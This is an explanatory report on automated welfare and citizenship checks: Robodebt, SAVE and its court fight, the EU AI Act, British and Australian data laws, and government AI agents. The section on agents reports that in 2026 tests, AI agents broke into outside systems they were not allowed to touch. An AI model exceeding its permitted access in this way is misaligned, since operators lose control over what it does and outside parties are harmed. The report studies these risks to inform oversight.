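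The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused a particular person, so this kind of challenge is useful when flags are secret. Its effect is harder to predict than a fixed rule's, because judges weigh each scheme on its facts. The ruling did not make linking welfare data unlawful in general, and the tax authority's childcare cases were separate.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the software as well as the decision. It treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The supplier of such a system must manage risks, test accuracy, check the training data and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically mentions the danger that overseers will rely too much on the output.

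The agency must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs, and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, these duties apply even if an official makes the final decision.

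These requirements do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems they were already using comply.

The Act's definition of AI also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was such a rule, so the Act probably would not cover it. Some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks are also exempt from the high-risk category, unless they profile people.

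### Britain's 2025 laws

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions by computer alone if they have a lawful basis for using the data. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health records, which matter for disability benefits.

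A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The organisation must tell the person about such a decision and let her respond to it, contest it, and have a human intervene. These protections can come after the decision, so an agency could stop Joan's benefit first and review the decision when she complains.

The Act does not specify how much time, evidence or authority makes human involvement meaningful. It requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make more detailed rules. HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions, which staff decided on poor evidence before the new test applied, show how hard meaningful involvement could be to judge. HMRC might pass if a court looked only at whether an official had considered each file, but would be less likely to pass if the court asked whether the official could realistically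 have spotted a mistake.

A second law, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, gives the government more data. The Department for Work and Pensions can require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the eligibility rules, for example because the balance is above the savings limit. The bank reports the account without sending details of the person's spending. Ministers have said that such a report is not proof of wrongdoing and that a person will decide how to respond. The caseworker will still need to find out whose money it is, because a carer like Ruth Hale might be holding her father's savings.

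An independent reviewer reports each year on the use of these bank checks. For the older National Fraud Initiative, a 2014 statute instead requires a code of practice on data matching, and the Cabinet Office must consult the Information Commissioner about it (Cabinet Office, 2015). Participating organisations remain responsible for whether their own procedures comply with the law.

### Australia's strict statute and how Robodebt avoided it

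Australia has had a detailed data-matching law for more than three decades. The Legislation Register's *Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990* (2016) gives the text as it stood in March 2016, during Robodebt's first year. Benefit agencies send identity, income and tax file number data to a matching unit, which gets tax records for up to four past years and looks for discrepancies. The unit must report people who may be missing out on a benefit as well as those who may have been paid too much.

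The Act controls the volume and age of the flags:

- Agencies can run at most nine matching cycles a year, one at a time.
- An agency that receives a result must destroy it within 90 days unless it has decided to act or investigate, or has selected it for this by sampling.
- It must start any action within 12 months. Only the most senior officials can extend this, and they cannot delegate the power.
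- Before it cuts a benefit or recovers an overpayment, it must send the details of the information and the proposed action, and give the person 28 days to object, orally or in writing.

Robodebt did not have to meet these limits because Human Services treated its matching of payroll data as a separate programme. According to OAIC's *Government data matching*, the 1990 Act governs certain matching that uses tax file numbers to detect incorrect payments, while the regulator's guidelines for other matching are voluntary. Human Services ran the Robodebt matching under the voluntary guidelines. The Royal Commission also doubted whether the exchange of data with the tax office was lawful, according to Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*.

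A tax file number is much better evidence that two records belong to the same person than a name and address, yet using it brings in the stricter rules. Parliament wanted those rules to control the spread of tax file numbers, but they also give agencies an incentive to match on weaker details.

The 1990 Act would have made Robodebt harder to run, but it might not have prevented the false debts. Under the 90-day rule, Human Services could not have kept unused results from past years until it found a cheaper way to process them. However, it might have asked for the tax data again. The Act also has no equivalent of the US rule on independent verification, and it would have allowed the agency to act after 28 days without an answer. Robodebt broke social security law, which still required proof of the debt.

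Services Australia, the main benefits agency, has since stopped matching records under the stricter 1990 Act. The national auditor, ANAO, found that the agency had neither documented its reasons for this decision nor sought legal advice on it.

Reform of the law on automated decisions has been slow. The Australian Government accepted all of the Royal Commission's recommendations at least in principle, and it consulted on a common legal framework from November 2024 to January 2025. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to explain in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they leave to computer programs and what personal information the programs use. The requirement also covers decisions made by a person if a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision, so an agency can't avoid it just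 by adding a caseworker. But Joan will not be able to learn from a general description in a privacy policy how the agency calculated her debt.

### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Ways to avoid it | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 1988 Act | A computer compares records to check or recover federal benefits | Agreement, board approval, public notice, verification, notice to the person | Exclusions, waivers, use of the agency's own records | Correction of records; damages for intentional or willful breaches |
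| GDPR Article 22 | A computer alone makes a significant decision | A legal ground and safeguards, usually including human review | Real human involvement | Complaint to the regulator; court action; compensation |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | An authority uses AI to decide on benefits or help decide | Testing, trained overseers, logs, notice to the person | Fixed rules written by people; some preparatory tasks | Explanation; complaint to the regulator |
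| Britain's 2025 data Act | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human review on request | Meaningful human involvement | Complaint to the regulator; court action; compensation |
| Australia's 1990 Act | Agencies match data under the statutory programme | Limits on cycles and storage; 28 days' notice | Matching outside the programme; exceptions for agency errors and criminal investigations | Complaint to the Information Commissioner |

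## Did privacy law restrain the US citizenship check built from merged records?

In May 2025, two US agencies linked their records so that states could check whether the people on their voter rolls were citizens. Thirteen months later, a federal judge ruled that the link violated the Privacy Act and two other laws. By then, states had run tens of millions of voters through the system. The Supreme Court suspended her order about three months later.

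US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the system, which is called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). Congress ordered its creation in 1986 so that agencies could check the status of immigrants who applied for benefits. The fullest account of the 2025 overhaul is *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an opinion issued on 22 June by Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The League, a civic group that registers voters, had sued together with a privacy organisation.

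### What changed in May 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. He also told the Social Security Administration (SSA) to open its databases to election officials. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new SAVE a week later. It differed from the old one in three main ways.

| | Old SAVE | New SAVE |
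|---|---|---|
| Whose records it can search | Immigrants, and citizens who had dealt with DHS, for example by sponsoring a relative | Also citizens by birth |
| Where the records come from | DHS and the State and Justice Departments | Also SSA's master file of Social Security numbers |
| How many people per search | One | A whole list |

The second change also let states search with all or part of a Social Security number. Before that, they needed a number that DHS had issued to the person, such as the one on a green card. Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, explain that election offices rarely have those numbers. The offices also had to pay for each search, so they seldom used SAVE.

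These inconveniences had limited how many voters a mistake could affect, just as manual checks at Australia's welfare agency had limited how many people a mistake could affect before Robodebt. Under the old system, election offices also had to request a manual search of other federal databases if the first search identified someone as a noncitizen or could not confirm their citizenship, according to the Brennan Center, a law institute that studies voting.

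USCIS promoted the new version as "a single, reliable source" for checking citizenship nationwide (Institute for Responsive Government, *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship*, 2025).

### How one search works

Marta Kowal, an invented nurse, moved from Poland to Texas and got a Social Security number in 2009, when she had a work visa. She became a citizen in 2018 and registered to vote. Her state now checks its roll:

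1. Upload. An election official puts Marta's name, date of birth and the last four digits of her Social Security number in a spreadsheet with everyone else's, and uploads it.
2. Match. SAVE automatically passes her details to SSA. A program searches the master file and tells DHS whether the name, date and number agree. It also supplies her full number, a code for her citizenship, and whether SSA has recorded her as born abroad or dead.
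3. Sort. If the code says "U.S. citizen", the search ends and the state need do nothing more. Marta's code is still the one for a foreigner with permission to work.
4. Search again, if there is a DHS number. If the state or SSA can supply one, SAVE searches immigration records too. Somebody reviews the responses before SAVE gives the state an answer. They would probably find that Marta had naturalised.
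5. Otherwise, stop. Without a DHS number, SAVE ends the search and asks the state to resubmit with one. The state probably doesn't have it, so it has to ask Marta for proof of citizenship.

Manual review happens only at the fourth step. If the files contain so little about Marta that her search goes straight to the fifth, nobody at DHS examines her case, even though DHS made her a citizen.

Her code is out of date because she had no duty to correct it. People do not have to tell SSA that they have become citizens until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. SSA uses the code to run its own programmes, and it acknowledged that the code might not be current if someone later used it for another purpose.

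Manual review does not remove every error either. According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS says its most common mistakes of this kind involve two groups. The first group were born abroad as citizens but never obtained an official record of it. The second group came as children with green cards and became citizens automatically through a parent, but never updated their records. An employee who searches the immigration files for either group may find nothing that contradicts the flag.

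### What officials knew before they told the public

The Privacy Act requires an agency to publish a notice at least 30 days before it puts a system of records to a new use, and to let people comment. DHS had published at least eight such notices about SAVE since 2001. This time, DHS published its notice after the launch, on 31 October 2025, and SSA followed on 12 November, more than five months after states could start searching.

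In internal privacy assessments from July and September, DHS staff wrote that the changes were "not in compliance" with the Act. They also warned that "shortfalls in data accuracy" in the SSA records could produce incomplete or false results. The department nevertheless assumed that SSA's data were accurate when it ran the searches.

DHS asked for comments too late for them to have much influence on the design. The new system took effect on the day the notice appeared, and the new uses of the data became official on 1 December, the last day for comments. States had already submitted more than 46 million voter queries by October, according to USCIS figures cited by Friedman and Orey. Many of the people searched could not have objected beforehand, because the government had not announced that it would use their Social Security records this way.

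The first attempt to stop the system in court failed in November 2025, when Judge Sooknanan refused an emergency request because the League had not shown that its members faced irreparable harm. Texas then cancelled some members' voter registrations, and the League returned to court with their sworn statements. When a court waits for proof of harm, it can protect other voters only after some have already been harmed.

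### What the judge decided

Sooknanan found the new SAVE unlawful on several grounds in June 2026. The simplest was the Social Security Act, which makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential. The government did not deny that SAVE disclosed them, but argued that the League had no right to sue over this and that other laws permitted the disclosure.

The Privacy Act ruling depended on whether checking voters was a "routine use" of SSA's records. Officials had added it to their published lists of such uses. Sooknanan held that publication was not enough, because SSA had collected the information for a different purpose, to decide who could work and who could claim benefits. The government replied that SSA issues Social Security numbers rather than collecting them. The judge answered that a number becomes part of a person's record once the agency attaches it to their name and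 other details.

The late notices were a separate breach of the Privacy Act. They also contributed to the third main finding, that the agencies had acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Because nobody could comment in advance, the agencies had not considered people who, like Marta, had not updated an old SSA record and had no reason to think it would affect their vote.

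She also rejected the government's main defence, which relied on a 1996 immigration law. One section of it, known as section 1373, bars anyone from restricting a government body's exchange of citizenship information with the immigration authorities, regardless of other laws. Sooknanan thought this stopped officials from obstructing an exchange but did not authorise a new database. She pointed out that the same 1996 law set up a small, temporary scheme for checking workers against SSA records, with strict limits on what SSA could reveal. Congress would have had little reason to write those limits if section 1373 already let SSA share everything.

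Sooknanan did not decide the claims under the 1988 computer-matching law, because she had already found enough reasons to set the system aside. She quoted the law's clause on national data banks only as background. Her ruling leaves open whether the law's protections apply to this kind of check. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the check concerns voting and the law mostly covers matching for federal benefits and debts.

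She also did not rely on the Privacy Act's accuracy rules, though she wrote in a footnote that the agencies had evidently broken them. Those rules address the errors in the individual cases most directly, because an agency could publish its notice on time, get a new law permitting the disclosure, and still send states an outdated citizenship code from 2009.

### Why the Supreme Court let SAVE restart

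In its *Defendants’ Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security asked Sooknanan to suspend her order while it appealed. She refused, and an appeals court panel agreed with her, two to one. The Supreme Court granted the request on 25 September in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026).

The majority accepted that the League could probably sue. SSA's records did not show that one of its Louisiana members had become a citizen, and having to prove her citizenship again would be a real injury. But the majority thought the League would probably lose because of section 1373. If no official may restrict the exchange of citizenship information with DHS, they reasoned, Congress must have authorised DHS to request and receive it. Otherwise an SSA official would break the Privacy Act by sending the information and section 1373 by withholding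 it. Section 1373 also requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship, which the majority took as a sign that Congress had something like the new SAVE in mind.

Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan. She argued that section 1373 restrains officials and agencies, but here a statute prohibited the disclosure. The majority called that distinction "illusory" because an official who withholds a record must invoke some law to do so. Jackson also objected that the majority had not considered how keeping SAVE running would affect voters. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) quotes her warning that states might cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens or make them prove their status before voting.

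The majority's textual argument is reasonable because section 1373 applies "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law". But the section is about citizenship and immigration status, and SSA also sends DHS full Social Security numbers and death records, so the argument explains some parts of SAVE better than others. The majority expected to reverse the entire Privacy Act ruling, even though a duty to publish a notice 30 days in advance does not obviously restrict anyone from sending information. The agencies could have met that duty by starting a little later.

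This was a prediction about the appeal, so the legality of the new SAVE remains undecided. The suspension lasts until the appeals court rules and the Supreme Court has dealt with any further appeal. The Supreme Court's docket listed no later order by the end of November 2026. If the government wins on section 1373, the League's claims about accuracy, the matching law and the Constitution could still go back to Sooknanan.

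A final ruling for the government would matter most for citizenship data. Section 1373 would not help an agency merge wage or health records, so the Privacy Act's limits on sharing those records would not change.

### How often are the flags wrong?

In its application to the Supreme Court, the government said that the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens. It is unclear whether that count includes inconclusive searches like Marta's. DHS's standard agreement tells states to contact those voters too, so more than 28,635 people may have had to prove their citizenship.

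The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the best independent measurement on 7 December 2026, using detailed data from four jurisdictions. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports the main result, that 22% of the people flagged turned out to be citizens. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, describes this as at least one in five "American voters", which is easy to misread because the figure covers only voters whom SAVE had flagged, and most voters are never flagged.

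Four jurisdictions cannot stand for 26 states, but the percentage gives a sense of scale. If it held everywhere, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens:

- Citizens flagged: 28,635 × 0.22 = about 6,300
- Share of everyone checked: 6,300 ÷ 65 million = about one in 10,000

If only 10% of the flags were on citizens, there would be about 2,900 of them, and at 40% about 11,500.

A false-flag rate of one in 10,000 is low for a test of this kind, but the errors are not spread evenly. A citizen born in Ohio is unlikely to be flagged because of an old immigration code. If one in ten of the voters checked had naturalised, and all the false flags fell on them, their risk would be about one in 1,000, and everyone else's would be close to zero.

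Several figures for SAVE's accuracy are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | Voters checked | How often SAVE flags someone |
| 22% | Flagged people in four jurisdictions | How many were citizens |
| 25% | Flagged people in Travis County, Texas | How many had already proved their citizenship |
| 98% | Cases that USCIS staff checked by hand | How often the agency says the manual check was right |

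USCIS lowered the last figure from 99% in its report to Congress, according to The Washington Times, while still describing SAVE's accuracy as high. Even if manual checks are 98% accurate, that rate doesn't apply to Marta's case, because her search ended before anyone reviewed it. The automatic flags could be much less accurate than the manual checks.

The official figures also don't reveal how many noncitizens SAVE misses. If SSA has someone down as a citizen, the search stops there.

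The Bipartisan Policy Center concludes that SAVE is poor as the sole judge of citizenship but valuable as a first screen. The results support this, since SAVE reduced 65 million names to a list averaging about 1,100 per state, which is short enough for officials to investigate each person. In a careful search using SAVE, Utah audited more than two million registrations in April 2026 and reported 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones, together about one in 40,000 registrations.

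### What states did with the flags

Texas told the court that it never cancelled a registration solely because of a SAVE result, since it carried out "additional verification" first. For the League's members, this verification was a letter giving them 30 days to send proof of citizenship. The state cancelled the registrations of those who did not send it.

Of the four naturalised citizens who gave statements, two sent their papers in time and stayed on the roll. The other two lost their registrations, one without knowing it, and neither had been reinstated when they gave their statements. The government answered that they had had the chance to correct their records. That is true, but officials could have searched for proof of citizenship before sending letters asking for it. In Travis County, a quarter of the people flagged had already proved their citizenship, so a search would have cleared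 them without a letter.

Failing to reply to a letter proves as little here as it did in Michigan's unemployment system. A citizen may ignore a letter questioning her citizenship because she thinks it is a scam, and a noncitizen who registered by mistake may also decide not to reply. The state cannot tell which of them it has removed, and if it counts everyone who failed to respond as a noncitizen, its figures will make SAVE look more accurate than it is.

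A person wrongly flagged as a noncitizen can also face a criminal inquiry, because it is a crime for noncitizens to vote in federal elections. Texas announced in October 2025 that it would refer people to its attorney general if they had voted and it deemed them noncitizens based on SAVE. The League of Women Voters (2025) complained that Texas, Louisiana and Virginia were already using the new searches to remove voters and open investigations.

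The damage before the November 2026 elections was probably limited. Federal law forbids states to remove voters systematically within 90 days of a federal election, although the government and some Republican officials argue that the ban should not protect noncitizens. The Supreme Court's majority noted that states could still investigate individuals during that period. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported five weeks before the vote that there had been no purges large enough to affect the results. Richer (2026) used to run voter registration in Arizona's largest county and does not support everything the government has done with citizenship data. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, he thought the decision might even make voter rolls slightly more accurate.

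The government's strongest argument for SAVE is that states have a legitimate need to know who is eligible to vote and few other ways to find out. Its lawyers told the Supreme Court that blocking the system made ineligible voters harder to detect and weakened public confidence in elections. But a state can use SAVE for that purpose and still confirm each flag before it writes to the voter, and the bulk search does not require it to cancel a registration after 30 days.

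### Other uses of the same citizenship records

SAVE is one of several projects that use old citizenship records for a new purpose. In 2026 Trump ordered DHS to compile a list of adult citizens for each state. A lower court blocked this for the states that sued, but in August the Supreme Court let the work go ahead in *Trump v. California* (2026). The justices thought the states probably had no right to sue, because the order instructed federal officials and no state had to use the lists. Someone with an out-of-date code like Marta's could be missing from such a list and would get no letter telling her so.

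That same month the Census Bureau published *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election* (2026), a study that linked the records of people who voted in 2020 to files from the tax, immigration and Social Security agencies. The bureau identified more than 128 million voter records as belonging to citizens and more than 24,000 as belonging to people who were not citizens at the time, or about one noncitizen for every 5,300 citizens. It still had another 32 million records to analyse.

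The bureau expressed high confidence in these links, but the analysts did not have the voters' names, so they could not ask anyone for proof. If the files wrongly listed one citizen in 10,000 as a foreigner, those errors alone would account for more than half of the 24,000. In *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, Richer (2026) objects that the bureau had never before investigated alleged voting crimes or the eligibility of individual voters.

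The bureau published only rounded totals, which cannot cause anyone to lose a registration. Section 1373 may affect whether the bureau could give DHS the names. In 1999 the Justice Department considered how the section related to census confidentiality and concluded that it did not clearly authorize officials to disclose information that another federal law required them to keep secret. The Supreme Court's provisional reading suggests the opposite.

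Inside DHS, another group of officials has been reviewing by hand people suspected of voting unlawfully. A whistleblower alleged in September 2026 that USCIS had moved fraud investigators to an "Unlawful Voter Initiative" and told them to review 40 people a day. Senator Padilla's office (2026), which made the allegations public, calculates that this allows about 12 minutes per person. By comparison, Carer's Allowance staff had roughly two hours per case. The investigators also allegedly had to accept the data they were given as accurate and create law-enforcement records on some of the people. If the account is right, a person reviewed every case but was not allowed to question the fact most likely to be wrong.

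DHS also plans to add driver's licence records to SAVE, according to the Fair Elections Center, a voting-rights group that opposes using the system on voter rolls. This could help naturalised citizens who showed a licensing office their new passport. For others, the licence record may date from the same years as the Social Security record, so one outdated record would seem to confirm the other.

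## What changes when an AI agent can search several agencies' records?

SAVE runs the same search on every voter, so a judge could read a description of it and work out which voters it would get wrong. An AI agent has no fixed search to describe. Given a name and a question, it opens a record and uses what it finds to choose the next one. It might find the naturalisation record that clears Marta Kowal, but it might also find an old address and treat that as evidence against her.

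### Which agents governments use

Most of the AI agents that government officials have described in public prepare work for staff and do not decide cases. The IRS, the US tax authority, has one in use and another in a pilot. In November 2025 it began rolling out Agentforce, a commercial product from Salesforce, in its legal office, its appeals office and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people in disputes with the IRS. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reports that the agents search and summarise cases and, according to a Salesforce executive, may not make final decisions or pay out money. Taxpayers go to two of those three offices to get mistakes corrected, so a summary that leaves out someone's best evidence could do a lot of harm there.

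The IRS pilot described in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) is closer to data matching. Existing models flag unusual tax returns, and the IRS compares those with other data to judge the risk of fraud. The agent would then read what the taxpayer sends in reply, summarise it, "build a case" and pass it to an employee for a decision. Jim Clifford, the official in charge, gave no date for deployment. He would like to share more data with other agencies, which the law currently limits.

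Official lists of AI projects can make agents look more common than they are. The US health department's reported AI uses rose by 65% in 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*, but more than half were pilots or had not started, and only a small share were agents. Across the government, agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact". That label is broad, covering both summaries of clinical data and a call-centre voicebot (Government Executive, 2026). The IRS lists a high-impact agentic tool that makes "bounded decisions", but FedScoop describes its roles as architect, engineer and product manager, so it probably helps build software rather than judge taxpayers.

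Immigration enforcement relies heavily on merged data but hardly at all on agents. In May 2026, the chief information officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) said that the agency made little use of agents and had no plans to do more (FedScoop, *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says*, 2026). ICE officers get leads from a system, built by the data company Palantir, that combines information about a person. In December 2025, USCIS, which runs SAVE, announced a vetting centre that will use AI and help from other agencies to re-examine applications USCIS has already approved (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *USCIS announces new Vetting Center*, 2025).

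US states are moving faster on benefits, because new federal rules will make them check people more often. Stanford FSI's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* counts six state agencies that have committed to AI tools for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 21 more that are considering them. The projects are at very different stages:

- In use: Michigan, the state that ran MiDAS, has a tool that helps staff read food assistance cases line by line before payment (News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026)).
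- In testing: Maryland is trying AI on benefit cases in a sandbox, a test environment separate from live cases. State policy forbids automated decisions without human input (Southern Maryland Chronicle's *State eyes AI for benefits efficiency* (2026)).
- Planned: New Mexico wants AI to merge datasets, check payslips and identify people who are exempt from the new work rules (Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*).
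- Budgeted: Florida's legislators have included a system that checks eligibility for food assistance in the 2027 budget (Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026)).

Maryland has a strong financial motive to lower its food assistance error rate, because the current rate of 13.64% could require it to pay up to $240 million a year towards benefits. The rate measures errors in payments, so wrongly refusing a family may not raise it.

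Other governments range from cautious to ambitious. Services Australia, which inherited Robodebt, writes in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, "We do not use AI to process claims." In Britain, Horton (2026) reports in *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge* that a casework assistant for benefits staff has won a civil service competition and £50,000 of technical support, but it is still only a proposal. The United Arab Emirates has announced that half of its government sectors and services will move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it. This encourages ministers to hurry, with no obvious incentive to report errors.

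### The official who called human review "untenable"

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, argued that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contractors for it. He wanted agents to do the work and report back. His conditions, reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), were that an agency have a good risk framework, an analysis of its networks and a protected zone within them, and that each agent have "minimal privileges, minimal role".

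Rojas was talking about IT and network security, not about deciding who gets food assistance, but his complaint about staffing applies more widely. The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its headcount has barely changed since, despite more than 4,000 hires (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). If an agency adopts AI agents because it has too few staff, it will also have too few staff to check them.

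Narrow permissions are a good defence against an agent opening the wrong database or taking an unauthorised action, but they don't stop it from misreading a file it is supposed to read.

### One eligibility check across three databases

Elena Duarte, a hypothetical cleaner, gets food assistance for herself and her son. She earns $1,500 a month, which is below the $2,300 income limit for two people. Her brother Marco lived with them in 2024 and helped with the rent. He moved to another city in 2025 but never updated the address on his driving licence.

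Suppose a benefits agency asks an AI agent whether Elena is still eligible. The agent can search the benefits files, the tax office's wage records and the driving licence register.

| What the agent does | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Finds Elena, her son and her wages in the benefits file | "Claimant earns $1,500 a month" |
| Reads a caseworker's note from 2024 that her brother Marco is staying and helping with the rent | "File indicates that Marco lives in the household" |
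| Searches the licence register for her address and finds a licence issued to Marco in 2024 | "Licence register confirms Marco's address" |
| Searches the wage records for Marco Duarte, finds three men and picks the one who works nearest | "Marco earns $2,800 a month" |
| Adds the wages and compares them with the limit for three people | "Household income $4,300, limit $2,900" |
| Does not open Elena's 2026 lease, on page 31 of the benefits file, which names only her and her son | Nothing |
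| Drafts a letter ending the benefit | The letter and a button marked "Approve" |

Each line on the reviewer's screen comes from a real record, and two of the records seem to confirm each other. To catch the mistake, she would have to ask how old the records are, how many people are named Marco Duarte and what else is in the file. If she reads the lease, she will probably clear Elena in a minute or two, but she can't tell from the screen that there is one.

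### Why an agent is harder to check than a fixed rule

The agent devised the comparison between food assistance claims and driving licences for Elena, and might never repeat it. No official had proposed a programme to make that comparison. An official who approves a fixed matching programme can look at its list of data fields and object to one, but approving an agent's access means approving every search it might compose. US law is unclear on whether a search for one person counts as matching.

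Each of the agent's permissions may be sensible by itself. The agency needs wage records to check Elena's income and the licence register to check her identity. Together, these permissions let the agent look up the pay of a man who has claimed nothing and may never have met her. The number of possible database pairs also grows quickly, from three with three databases to 45 with ten.

A fixed rule compares fields such as dates and amounts, whereas an agent can also draw conclusions from caseworkers' notes, letters and scanned documents. This helps when the important fact is in a letter. But a caseworker who writes that a client's brother is staying with her does not expect a program to treat the note as evidence of household income two years later, and nobody updates the record when he leaves.

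The agent may also treat like cases differently. If Elena's neighbour has the same family history, the agent might open the neighbour's lease first and leave her benefit unchanged. Suppose an agent gives the right yes-or-no answer 95% of the time and its errors are random. Two runs on the same case will then disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), or in 950 of 10,000 cases. An agency could use those disagreements to find doubtful cases, but inconsistent errors make it harder for claimants to challenge decisions as a group. Robodebt made the same mistake with everyone, so welfare groups could work out the rule within months and recipients could bring one class action. If the agent makes a different mistake in each file, a tribunal ruling for Elena does little to help other claimants.

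Written reasons may not help her much either. An expert could recalculate Leo Marsh's Robodebt-style debt from the averaging formula, but an agent's explanation is more text from the same language model, and it can sound right without describing what produced the result. Elena's letter might cite the licence even though the model had already arrived at three people after reading the note. If she then proves that Marco's licence is out of date, she may not have addressed the actual reason for the result.

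An agent's power to act on its conclusions matters as much as how it reaches them. A mistaken draft harms nobody until an official sends it, but an agent that can file the letter and stop the payment could act with as little review as MiDAS did. An agent may also exceed the limits its operators set. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents from several leading AI companies broke into outside systems they were not supposed to touch.

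Even a careful agency can run out of reviewers. Suppose an office has 50 of them, with 24,000 working minutes a day between them.

| Work the agent sends | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 200 cases a day | 2 hours |
| 2,000 cases a day | 12 minutes |
| 10,000 cases a day | 2.4 minutes |
| 10,000 cases a day, with approval of each of 12 steps | 12 seconds per step |

The first row covers what Carer's Allowance investigators had. The last row shows why asking for more approvals can make each one less useful.

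### How reliable are the agents and their reviewers?

There is little public evidence on how accurately language models decide eligibility. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites benchmarks on which agents are getting better at work similar to a government office's, but notes that testing agents on actual government tasks remains difficult. An internal study at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rated 94% of the reports from an OpenAI research agent successful and of high quality. But a research report can be good despite a minor mistake, whereas any mistake in a decision about Elena's household would matter.

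A system can answer most questions correctly and still get a larger share of people's cases wrong, as figures from the Department of Veterans Affairs show. FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the department got 94% of individual issues right but only 83% of whole claims. A claim can involve several medical conditions, and one wrong answer makes the whole claim wrong. If a typical claim had three issues and the errors were independent, the expected share of correct claims would be 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 83%. These figures appear to cover the department's claims work in general, so they don't measure the accuracy of its AI. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to get a person's household, identity and wages all right.

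*AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, passed on complaints from some of the department's employees that claims tools were giving them incorrect information. This account is second-hand and includes no numbers, but it fits the finding from Allegheny County that experienced staff can recognise some bad outputs.

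Other official success rates do not show how often agencies acted against the wrong people. ICE says its Palantir system has an 80% success rate, up from about 30% for the one it replaced. A success means that officers who go to a location leave with somebody in handcuffs. The increase suggests that better-merged data helps officers find people, but an arrest does not prove that they found the right person or had good grounds to hold that person. Similarly, Clifford's figure of 99% for stopping identity-theft refund fraud does not measure how many honest taxpayers the IRS held up.

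There is even less direct evidence on how well officials review agents' work in benefit or tax cases before approving it. Studies of risk scores and data matches are the closest substitute, but they may overstate how well officials would catch an agent's mistakes. Allegheny's hotline workers had heard the caller, so they could compare the score with what they had been told. An IRS employee who starts from an agent's summary of a taxpayer's letter has only the information the agent selected unless she opens the letter, and the pilot is meant to save her the time of doing that.

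Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, asks what the IRS would have to keep so that a taxpayer could find out what the agent had left out. That is also the right question for Elena's case, because even if everything in the summary could be traced to a record, the lease would still be missing.

Agencies have not always done the preparatory work. A September 2026 report found that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed some of them for risk (Cohn 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). The US standards institute began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, but in May there was still no framework written for federal agencies.

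### The case for letting agents read the files

Many of the worst failures in data matching happened because nobody read the file, and agents are good at reading files. Robodebt's designers removed caseworkers from the process because there were too many files to review by hand. An agent could have checked every file for payslips and drafted a request to the employer where there were none, so it would not have needed to average income.

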